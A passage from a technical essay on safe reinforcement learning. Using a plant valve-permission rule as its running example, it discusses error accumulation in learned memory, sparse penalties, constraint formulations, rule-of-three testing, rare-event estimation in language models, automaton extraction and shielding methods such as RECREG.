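But clusters also make the average a poor guide to any particular plant. Suppose the agent gets 1 in 100 reads wrong on quiet nights and none wrong otherwise, and quiet nights make up 1% of its episodes. Its average lapse rate is again 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 reads per episode, about 1% of all episodes contain a lapse instead of 9.5%. Yet a plant where every night is quiet would have a lapse almost every night.

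### How long one error lasts

When a network stores the bit, or a language model relies on its own written notes, an error carries over into later steps, and how long it lasts depends on the automaton.

Suppose that each event wrongly flips the stored bit with probability $e$, and that a share $w$ of events are writes. Each write replaces the stored bit and so removes any earlier error. If $x$ is the chance that the bit is wrong now, then after one more event it is

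$$x' = e + (1-w)(1-2e)\,x$$

For a small error rate $e$ and a write rate $w$, the fraction of time the bit is wrong settles at about $e/w$. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and one write every ten events, that is about 0.1%, however long the log is.

Parity has no writes, so the bit is right whenever the number of errors so far is even. If $a_n$ is the chance that it is right after $n$ events, then

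$$a_{n+1} = a_n(1-e) + (1-a_n)\,e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $a_{n+1} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(a_n - \tfrac12)$. The lead over guessing therefore shrinks by the same factor at every event. Starting from a correct bit, the accuracy is

$$a_n = \frac{1+(1-2e)^n}{2}$$

A violation state is worse again, because a second error can't cancel the first. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state a rejecting sink. The table compares the three cases when each event brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of the error in question:

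| Events | Flip-flop bit is right | Parity bit is right | No violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 56.8% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 0.005% |

The flip-flop's recovery does more to preserve accuracy than to prevent rule violations. A corrupted bit lasts ten events on average, until the next write. If reads are as common as writes, a write corrects half of the corruptions before the agent reads the bit. In the other half, the agent reads the wrong bit at least once and may open a locked valve. If it does, the next "lock" event corrects its memory but doesn't undo the violation.

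### Penalties that training never samples

An obvious way to prevent violations is to train the agent with a large penalty for them. Omi and colleagues do this by replacing the usual reward with a penalty whenever the automaton moves into the sink. This can work well when violations are common, but it runs into difficulty when they are already rare.

Take an agent that breaks the rule once in a million episodes. The chance that 100,000 training episodes contain no violation is

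$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

Even a million episodes contain none about 37% of the time.

Reinforcement learning algorithms of the policy-gradient type learn from a sample of episodes. In simplified form, they change the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (G_i - b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward (the return) of episode $i$, $b$ is a typical return for comparison, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The update makes actions from better-than-typical episodes more likely and actions from other episodes less likely. The penalty affects the update only through $G_i$, so if none of the $N$ episodes contains a violation, the update is the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10 billion.

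A larger penalty makes each rare sample more extreme without making it more frequent. With a penalty of one million points, the agent's true expected loss from violations is one point per episode. These are the averages that 100,000 episodes would show:

| Violations in the sample | Probability | Average penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0 |
| One | 9.0% | 10 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 20 or more |

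No sample of this size can show the true value of 1. When a violation occurs, the simplified formula applies the violation's huge negative return to every action in the episode, including hundreds of correct ones. The agent might learn to read the permission more carefully, but might also learn to leave the valve alone.

The guarantee that Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove for their training method gives a sense of the numbers involved. Part of their condition is that each update uses at least

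$$N \ge \frac{2B^2 \ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $B$ limits the size of the safety signal from one episode, $\epsilon$ is the permitted sampling error and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. If the signal only records whether the episode was safe, $B$ is at most 1. An error of one percentage point with $\delta$ at 5% then takes about 88,000 episodes per update. The number grows with the square of $B$, so a signal a thousand times larger takes a million times as many episodes for the same absolute error. This condition is sufficient, and training may succeed with far fewer episodes. Mestres and colleagues did train policies that worked on a real humanoid robot and a drone, but they note that these experiments don't meet all the assumptions behind the guarantee.

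Sparse costs cause problems in training even when violations are much more common than one in a million. In the navigation tasks in *SB-TRPO* (2025), a simulated robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard. Small enough updates are guaranteed in theory to improve both reward and safety, but the training curves deviated from this guarantee. The paper attributes the deviation to sparse costs, limited samples and approximations. The method still achieved higher returns and fewer violations than every method it was compared with.

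Agents usually fail more often early in training, so they have fewer failures to learn from as they improve. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 episodes. The median agent of the five they tested still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a run as long as its entire training would contain fewer than three falls. Learning from past failures also doesn't necessarily prevent others. One of the agents didn't fall when restarted from any of the starting positions that had led to a fall in training, but it still fell from other positions.

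Changing the agent's training episodes helps far more than raising the penalty. Suppose that one episode in 100,000 has a "lock" buried far back in the log, and that the agent breaks the rule in 10% of those episodes and in no others. That is one violation per million episodes. If half of the training episodes are of this kind, 100,000 episodes will contain about 5,000 violations. The same approach worked best for Liu and colleagues on the flip-flop, and it has the same weakness, which is that the engineers need to know which episodes are dangerous.

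Developers can also train the agent directly to read permissions from the log. The log determines the correct permission, so a program can check every read, even when a mistake would be harmless. If one lapse in 1,000 leads to a violation, an agent with one violation per million episodes has about 100 lapses in 100,000 episodes. Training on return alone penalizes almost none of them.

### Three forms of constraint

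Engineers can also leave the reward alone and add a separate limit on violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing such limits. Three basic forms cover what matters for the valve:

| Form | Requirement | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \xi$ | The average total cost per episode |
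| Violation probability | $\Pr[\text{a violation at any time}] \le \xi$ | The share of episodes with a violation |
| Probability one | $\Pr[\text{no violation}] = 1$ | Violations of any frequency |

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, for example 1 each time a locked valve is opened, and $\xi$ is the limit. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later costs count for less.

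The agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation per read has an undiscounted expected cost of 0.01 in an episode of 1,000 reads, and a violation probability of about 1%. It therefore meets a limit of 0.05 in either of the first two forms but fails the third.

Expected cost treats 50 violations in one episode the same as one violation in each of 50 episodes. If a rare fault made an agent open the locked valve 50 times in one episode out of 5,000, its expected cost would also be 0.01, but its violation probability would be only 0.02%. By Boole's inequality, a limit on the expected number of violations also limits the probability of having any. The converse is false, because a few bad episodes can each contain very many violations. Mestres and colleagues also note that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent.

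Discounting makes a bigger difference than clustering. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at read 1,000 counts only 0.00004 times as much as one at the start. The weights sum to at most 100, so the agent's expected discounted cost never exceeds 0.001, even over a million reads, by which point it will almost certainly have broken the rule. An engineer who used this standard discount factor and a limit of 0.05 would conclude that the agent was safe by a factor of 50.

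An expected-cost constraint can limit the violation probability directly if the cost is undiscounted and equals 1 when the agent first enters the violation state and 0 at every other step. The total cost is then 1 in episodes with a violation and 0 in the others, so its average is the violation probability. Mestres and colleagues write their probability constraint this way, as the average of a signal that depends on the whole episode. The problem with expected-cost constraints therefore comes more from which quantity is averaged than from averaging.

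A limit on **violation probability** suits a rule with a state that the automaton never leaves. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reduces the problem to the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state in the combined environment and automaton. It divides the total permitted risk $\epsilon$ among the steps, so each step of a $T$-step episode can have $\epsilon/T$. A 5% limit over 1,000 reads allows a risk of 1 in 20,000 per read. The example agent is well within this limit, but it would use all of the permitted risk if all its lapses happened while the valve was locked.

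If an agent never stops, its step budgets must add up to a finite total, so they must shrink toward zero. At a constant violation rate, however low, the chance of at least one violation eventually exceeds any limit below 100%. The plant's limit therefore has to cover a stated period, such as a shift or a year, before a lapse rate can meet it.

According to Wachi and colleagues, limits of this kind are difficult to train for directly, so most methods approximate them. For example, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability with a cumulative cost, so it aims to meet the limit on average. It then tightens the limit by a margin. With the right margin, the original guarantee still holds up to a chosen time.

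A constraint that must hold with **probability one** allows no lapses. The agent violates it if there is any chance that it will misread a locked valve and open it, however rarely that would happen. Even an agent that reads every valve correctly might violate it, because many learned agents sample their actions from a softmax, which gives every action some probability, including opening a valve that the agent correctly believes to be locked. Meeting this constraint generally requires something outside the learned policy that blocks the action, such as a shield.

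Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter forms usually give more safety but less reward, and that the right choice depends on how much safety the application needs.

### Some violations are tolerable

Many rules permit a known rate of failure, and for these a rare lapse may not matter. If opening a locked valve spoils a batch worth a few hundred dollars, the plant can treat violations as an operating cost. If operators can close the valve again without harm, the automaton shouldn't have a permanent violation state, and counting violations would describe the damage better.

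Even a serious violation can be acceptable if it is rare enough. If 50 plants each run one episode a day, a rate of one violation per million episodes means one violation across all the plants about every 55 years, which an engineer could reasonably accept for many hazards. At 1% per episode, they would have about 183 violations a year. A rate that sounds small for one agent may be intolerable across all its copies, so the limit has to apply to the whole fleet. Operators also need to know the rate under their own plants' conditions, such as quiet nights, and an average that includes few of those nights doesn't provide it.

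### Ordinary tasks can fail on one error too

Errors also compound in tasks that have nothing to do with safety. A single wrong bit ruins an MD5 digest, and Sinha and colleagues use the same formula for long tasks as the one for lapses. If an agent earns its reward only for a flawless episode of 1,000 steps, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step lowers its average reward by 9.5%.

This objection shows that rare errors can matter for reward too. But an agent trained on such a task would meet about 9,500 failures in 100,000 episodes, which gives it plenty to learn from. A violation that requires a lapse, a lock and an attempt to open the valve all at once is much rarer in training. Failed tasks are also often repeatable. Someone who notices a wrong digest can run the procedure again, but nobody can undo the release of a tank's contents. Where a failed task can't be repeated, or a violation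 is easy to undo, the distinction between failed tasks and violations mostly disappears.

### A well-chosen penalty

The most fundamental objection is that average reward is the right measure as long as the reward fully accounts for the harm of a violation. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

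The objection is largely correct in principle for the valve. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles has a negative expected return, so expected reward is enough to show that the company should not deploy it, without a separate constraint.

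A penalty still can't always replace a constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that the best policy under a constraint may have to act at random, which a single reward can't enforce. Suppose that opening a valve in some situation earns 1 point and causes a violation 1% of the time, and that the limit is 0.5%. The best permitted policy opens the valve half of the time. If the penalty for a violation is below 100 points, the agent does best by always opening the valve, and if it is above 100, by never opening it. At exactly 100, the agent earns the same on average however often it opens the valve, even if it breaks the limit. This is a problem for an engineer who starts with a limit and looks for a matching penalty, but less of a problem for one who already knows how large the penalty should be and so doesn't need the limit.

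A penalty also works only through what the agent believes. Suppose that opening an unlocked valve earns 1 point, that opening a locked one costs $L$, and that the agent gives a probability $b$ to the valve being locked. Opening is worthwhile if

$$(1-b) - bL > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad b < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of $L = 9{,}999$, the agent should wait unless it is at least 99.99% sure that it has permission. This threshold protects against mistakes when the log leaves the agent uncertain. But if a lapse makes the agent 99.9999% sure that it has permission when it doesn't, it will still open the valve, and the penalty would have to be about a million to stop it.

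Finally, even the right measure can be hard to estimate. In Uesato and colleagues' example, a car that crashes once in 50 million miles is worse than no car at all. A million-mile test drive would end without a crash about 98% of the time, and the average return would look excellent.

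## How much testing would show that lapses are rare enough?

A test without a single error still leaves room for a small error rate, and how small depends on the length of the test. If an agent misreads its permission with probability $p$ at each read, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through $n$ reads without a lapse is $(1-p)^n$. An engineer can rule out every $p$ that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The largest $p$ that remains satisfies

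$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. This is called the rule of three. If $n$ independent tests produce no errors, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Drug companies use the same rule when a side effect hasn't appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement and stresses that the absence of a side effect in a trial doesn't show that the drug is harmless.

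The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above $3/n$ has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that an agent that passes has an error rate below $3/n$. For a smaller chance $\delta$ of passing, the bound is $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, or about $4.6/n$ at 99% confidence and $6.9/n$ at 99.9%.

### Three million clean reads

Suppose the plant must have fewer than one violation per 1,000 episodes, and each episode has 1,000 reads. If every lapse counts as a violation, Boole's inequality shows that a lapse rate of at most one in a million reads is low enough. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million reads without a lapse, or 3,000 full episodes.

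Lapses often cluster, so reads within an episode may not be independent. The 3,000 episodes are still enough, because the engineer can apply the rule to whole episodes. If none of 3,000 independent episodes contains a violation, the share of episodes with one is below $3/3{,}000$. But 3 million reads from 30 very long logs would count as only 30 independent trials, and finding no violations in them would show only that the share of bad logs is below about 10%.

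An agent has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably:

| True lapse rate | Chance of 3 million clean reads |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5% |
| 1 in 3 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% |
| 1 in 60 million | 95% |

An engineer could allow one error, but would then need about 4.7 million reads for the same bound.

Retesting weakens the result. If engineers retrain the agent after each failed test and try again, a bad version gets a new 5% chance every time. Over ten versions that are all just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use a formula that corrects for this in a similar situation. The $i$-th test has

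$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

samples, where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate. Each test has half the chance of a false pass that the one before had, so all of them together stay below $\delta$. For one in a million at 95% confidence, the first test needs 3.7 million reads and the tenth 9.9 million.

Lower limits quickly become impractical to test. If 50 plants each produce one log a day, collecting 3,000 episodes takes 60 days. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one in a million episodes would require 3 million episodes, which would take about 164 years to collect. The engineers would have to generate artificial logs, and the bound would then apply to whatever their generator produces.

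### One distribution, one length, one checkpoint

A clean test bounds the error rate only on inputs like those in the test. Suppose quiet nights make up 1% of the test episodes but 30% of the episodes at a particular plant. An agent that fails only on quiet nights will fail 30 times as often at that plant, so the 3,000 clean episodes show only that its violation rate there is below 3%, instead of 0.1%. The test gives no bound for kinds of episode it never included. Similarly, the transformers that got every ordinary flip-flop string right failed on sparse and dense ones.

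*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a 2016 case in which Kyle Gorman and Richard Sproat trained an LSTM-based network to normalize numbers. The network made no errors on 2.2 million development examples. By the rule of three, its error rate would be below 1.4 in a million, so a further 240,000 examples should have produced at most 0.3 errors on average. The network still made occasional errors on them, at a rate below 1 in 10,000. One possible reason is that researchers usually use development examples to choose between versions of a network, which favors versions that happen to do well on those examples. A test set therefore has to exclude examples used to choose the network as well as those used to train it.

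A lapse rate measured in episodes of 1,000 reads may not hold in episodes of 10,000, because accuracy per read can fall as the log grows.

The bound also applies only to a single set of weights. Error rates can change with the random seed and even between checkpoints of one training run, as Liu and colleagues found with the flip-flop. So if engineers retrain the agent, even on the same data, they have to restart the count of clean reads from zero.

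The rule of three also applies to the training procedure if each training run counts as one trial. All 100 of Liu and colleagues' LSTM runs were free of errors on the rare strings, which suggests that fewer than about 3% of such runs would fail the same test. Repeating the training 100 times is practical for such a small network, but nobody does this for a large language model.

### Testing every input up to a given size

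For short inputs, engineers can avoid statistics by testing all of them. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest size up to which it solves every instance of a problem correctly. These were the results for GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI:

| Task | Horizon | Example of a failure at the next size |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 4 bits | answered "odd" for 11000 |
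| Balanced parentheses | 10 characters | accepted an unbalanced string of 11 |
| Multiplication | factors up to 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (correct: 10,414) |
| Fewest colors for a graph | 4 nodes | answered 3 for a five-node graph that needs 2 |

In a toggle log, 11000 stands for two presses followed by three temperature readings. The valve starts and ends locked, but the model's answer would mean that it is unlocked.

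The conditions were demanding because GPT-5.2 had no tools and was prompted for only the answer, so it couldn't use a scratchpad. The definition also assumes that the model always picks its most probable next token. These figures don't describe the newer models that have since replaced GPT-5.2.

The horizon is a strict but unstable measure. If a model with a horizon of 100 makes one mistake at size 10, its horizon drops to 9. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm, but it makes the horizon a poor guide to how often a model fails. A model that gets one five-bit string wrong has the same horizon as one that gets half of them wrong. In tests of the Qwen2.5 models on multiplication, the 3-billion-parameter model had a horizon of 15 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a horizon of 20, although the larger model was more accurate overall. The 14-billion-parameter model's horizon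 ranged from 26 to 43 depending on how the prompt was worded. Sato suggests measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result.

Within the horizon, the result is exact for that model and prompt and needs no assumption about which inputs are common. But the number of inputs grows too fast for the method to reach the length of a real log:

| Strings of up to | Number of strings |
|---|---|
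| 4 bits | 30 |
| 20 bits | 2.1 million |
| 40 bits | 2.2 trillion |

Sato's improved algorithm made the multiplication test up to 11 times faster. On parity, the same speedup would let the test cover inputs only three bits longer.

### Oversampling rare inputs

If engineers know which inputs are dangerous, they can test those more often and correct for it afterwards. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of log $x$ in normal operation and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test. The normal error rate is then

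$$\Pr[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{error on } x]\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the agent makes an error and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each error counts for less the more the test has oversampled its log. The formula requires that the test can produce every log on which the agent might fail.

In the plant's log, about 1 in 38,000 reads follows 100 events without a lock or an unlock. An engineer can generate 10,000 such reads directly. If the agent gets 100 of them wrong, its error rate on them is 1%, and these errors add about 1 in 3.8 million to its overall lapse rate. An ordinary test would need an average of about 3.8 million reads to find one of them.

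If the agent gets all 10,000 right, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1 in 125 million reads on this kind of lapse. That is a low limit for such a small test, but it covers only long gaps. Showing that lapses on all other reads are rarer than one in a million still takes a separate test of about 3 million reads. Oversampling is therefore much better for measuring a known weakness than for ruling out unknown ones.

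The test distribution also can't be too far from the normal one. For example, a typical sparse flip-flop string is about $10^{17}$ times less probable under the training distribution than in the sparse test set. Errors on such strings reveal a flaw in the network, but after reweighting they add almost nothing to an estimate of the ordinary error rate.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

When engineers don't know which inputs are dangerous, an algorithm can search for them. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied such searches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose an output token and estimated how often it would be the model's top choice on random inputs. In the valve example, the inputs could be logs that end with the valve locked, and the output could be "unlocked".

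"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, as measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method then got only 65,536 runs of the model. If a token never appears in a random sample of that size, the sample shows only that its rate is below about 1 in 22,000, and can't distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

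Two of the methods use importance sampling. They use the model's gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output, to find inputs that make the chosen output more likely. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need to find a failing input. It splits the model's last internal vector for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

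Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these experiments, and both approaches beat random sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-examined the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often produced no examples of the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for such zeros with a formula they fitted to the true probabilities, which an engineer wouldn't have. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

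Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more across outputs. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates. For a valve, an estimate that is too high leads to extra testing, while a false zero could put an unsafe agent into service, so the cautious method may be better even though it is less accurate.

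Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds, so they can't guarantee that lapses are rare. The experiments used small models, single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, unlike the events in a plant's log. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to the full answers of larger models and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They also found that rewording a prompt could change the rate by orders of magnitude.

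### Extracting an automaton

Another approach is to work out which automaton the network has actually learned and compare it with the intended one. Weiss and colleagues do this for recurrent networks with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

1. L\* runs the network on chosen strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits its answers.
2. A separate procedure divides the network's hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state, which gives a second, rougher automaton.
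3. A search follows both automata in parallel, starting with the shortest strings, until they conflict. The network's own answers then settle which automaton is wrong. If it is the first, L\* uses the string as a counterexample to correct it. If it is the second, the procedure divides one of the regions.

The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

This search can find errors that an ordinary test misses. One LSTM had learned to recognize simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

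When a network has learned its task well, the method often recovers the right automaton exactly, as it did in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages. When the network is flawed, the automaton tends to keep growing. The one for email addresses had reached 134 states when time ran out, and it classified the training strings hardly better than guessing would. An extraction that doesn't finish is thus a sign that the network may be flawed.

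An extraction that does finish is weaker evidence, because agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that the network agrees with them. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the method to one-layer transformers. They trained three models on the parity of 32-bit strings and recovered the correct two-state automaton from two of them. Yet on strings of 100 bits, the three models made their first mistake after about 17 bits on average and were right only 46% of the time over the last ten bits. The search probably stopped at strings short enough for the models to get right.

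The method was more informative about missing states. Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on legal strings, which never enter the state that marks a string as permanently invalid. For three languages, the automata they extracted matched the intended ones but lacked this state. The missing state corresponds to the valve's violation state, so a network trained only on logs without violations may never learn to recognize a violation. Adriaensen and Maene note that a common accuracy measure can give a perfect score to a model that has learned the wrong language in this way.

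da Silva and Yovine replace the search through hidden states with random sampling, so their method works on any model that answers yes or no, including a transformer. This also gives the extraction a statistical guarantee, although only for inputs from the distribution it samples. Suppose the extracted automaton is exactly the rule for the permission bit. Showing that the network departs from it on fewer than one input in a million still takes at least 3.7 million random comparisons without a disagreement, slightly more than testing the network against the rule directly.

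## Does an explicit automaton protect an agent better than learned memory?

A program can track the valve's permission with the three-state table and one variable for the current state. For each event, it looks up the next state and stores it. It can't lose a "lock" from ten thousand entries ago, and it handles a toggle button as easily as separate lock and unlock buttons, because both are table lookups. An agent with this program doesn't need to learn state tracking for this rule, but it can still break the rule if it ignores the state, if the table is wrong, or if the program receives the wrong events.

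### Adding the state to what the agent sees

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the current situation contains everything that matters for the next reward. The permission rule violates this assumption, because the same temperature reading can follow a "lock" or an "unlock". Running the automaton beside the environment solves the problem. At each step the agent receives a pair $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the current state of the plant and $q$ is the state of the automaton. When action $a$ takes the plant from $s$ to $s'$, a labelling function $L$ names the event that has just happened, such as "lock", and the automaton makes the matching move. The pair has the transition probabilities

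$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the plant's own transition probability. This is the product construction. The formula contains the current pair and the action but no earlier history.

A rule about whole histories thus becomes a rule about states to avoid, which is the reduction that Goodall and Belardinelli rely on.

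A reward machine uses the same pair to set the reward. Suppose opening the valve earns 1 point when it is unlocked and loses 9 when it is locked, waiting earns nothing, and the valve is unlocked on half of the occasions when the agent could open it. An agent that sees only the latest reading averages $(1-9)/2=-4$ points from opening the valve, so its best policy is never to open it. An agent that also sees $q$ can open the valve only when it is unlocked, which earns an average of 0.5 points per occasion. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that the reward now depends only on the joint state, so standard learning algorithms work again.

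The automaton supplies only the part of the history that the rule needs. If the agent also has to remember which operator asked for the valve, it needs another memory.

Knowing the automaton also helps with violations that almost never occur in training. Whenever the agent opens an unlocked valve, a program can compute the reward and next state that would have followed if the automaton had been in Locked, and add this imagined violation to the training data. Goodall and Belardinelli take these "counterfactual experiences" from research on reward machines. An agent that never opens a locked valve in training can still learn from thousands of examples of the penalty. The method requires that the plant would behave the same way whether or not the automaton was in Locked.

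### Blocking unsafe actions

An agent that samples its actions can still take a forbidden one, even when it correctly observes what is permitted. A shield prevents this with a program that checks, before each action, which state the automaton would enter, and blocks any action that leads to Violation.

The shield for the permission rule needs only one line, which blocks "open" if the state is Locked. This works no matter how badly the agent has learned its task, provided that the shield controls every route to the valve and no "lock" arrives between the check and the opening.

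Other rules require the shield to look ahead. Suppose the valve must never *be* open while it is locked, and it takes ten seconds to close. Opening it is then risky even in Unlocked, since a "lock" could arrive before the agent can close it. To assess this risk, the shield needs a model of how the plant behaves as well as the rule.

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, is a shield for such cases. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimize the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Each step works like this:

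1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. RECREG estimates the chance of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes this action and the backup policy takes over afterwards.
3. If the estimate is below the risk budget for this step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

If the budgets add up to at most $\epsilon$, the chance of a violation is at most $\epsilon$, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof assumes that the backup policy meets this limit from every starting state and that the check in step 2 is correct. When RECREG has to learn from experience, the proof also assumes that the danger of an unsafe action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a submarine that runs out of oxygen within a limited time if it doesn't surface.

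RECREG has three versions, which differ in how they carry out step 2. One knows the environment's transition probabilities, one estimates them from experience, and one learns the risk directly without a model. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation in four small environments, averaged over the end of training:

| Environment | Required | Q-learning without a constraint | Known probabilities | Estimated probabilities | No model |
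|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 36.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Media streaming | 96% | 0% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| Colored grid with bombs | 99% | 0% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 39.6% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 89.4% |

The 95.1% for media streaming is within sampling error of the target, but the 89.4% for Mini Pacman clearly misses it. All three versions track the rule with the same exact automaton, so faulty memory can't explain the miss. They differ in how much information they have about the environment. In Mini Pacman, the version without a model was no safer than TRPO-Lag, a method that adjusts a penalty during training, and it earned a lower return. The version with estimated probabilities came close to the safety target but earned a return of only 0.063, compared with 0.995 for the version given the true probabilities.

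The guarantee for estimated probabilities also requires a great deal of data. The agent has to try every action in every state on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \ln\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}$$

times, where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger shows, $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the risk budget per step, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the estimates are too inaccurate. With a budget of 1 in 20,000 per step (a 5% limit over 1,000 steps) and $H = 30$, the first factor alone is 360 billion. RECREG can work with far less data, as the table shows, but then without this guarantee.

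### RECREG on a video game

Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for larger problems, based on DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined sequences. They tested it on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule said that the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must never run out of oxygen and must never be hit. Another said that it must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. These are the violation rates per 10,000, with the return in brackets:

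| Method | Oxygen, hits and surfacing | Surface within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without a constraint | 5.3 (2,440) | 17.9 (2,440) |
| DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty | 9.8 (706) | 1.9 (580) |
| AMBS, an earlier shield | 4.2 (2,350) | 2.0 (2,480) |
| RECREG | 4.4 (3,140) | 2.5 (2,700) |

RECREG had the highest return in both cases, and it reduced violations of the 30-step rule by a factor of seven. On the other rule, its improvement over the unconstrained agent was barely larger than the uncertainty across the five runs. That rule largely describes good play, so the unconstrained agent had an incentive to follow it anyway.

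The proof doesn't cover these results. Each step had a risk budget of 1%, and an episode could last 27,000 steps, so the budgets could add up to far more than 100%. The risk estimates were also rough. RECREG simulated 512 futures for each check, but Goodall and Belardinelli's bound requires about 26,500 to estimate a risk to within one percentage point with 99% confidence.

More importantly, the agent in this version doesn't receive the automaton's state. The automaton marks violations in the training data, and a recurrent network learns to predict them from its own memory of the game. The Seaquest experiments therefore test a shield that relies on learned memory. In a plant, such a shield could make the same sporadic errors as the agent it supervises.

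### How well agents learn to remember

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, turned finite automata into POMDPs, decision problems where the agent sees only part of the current state. The agent sees a string one symbol at a time. When an end marker appears, the agent must accept or reject the string, and it earns one point for the right answer. The full state consists of the automaton's state and the current symbol, but the agent sees only the symbol.

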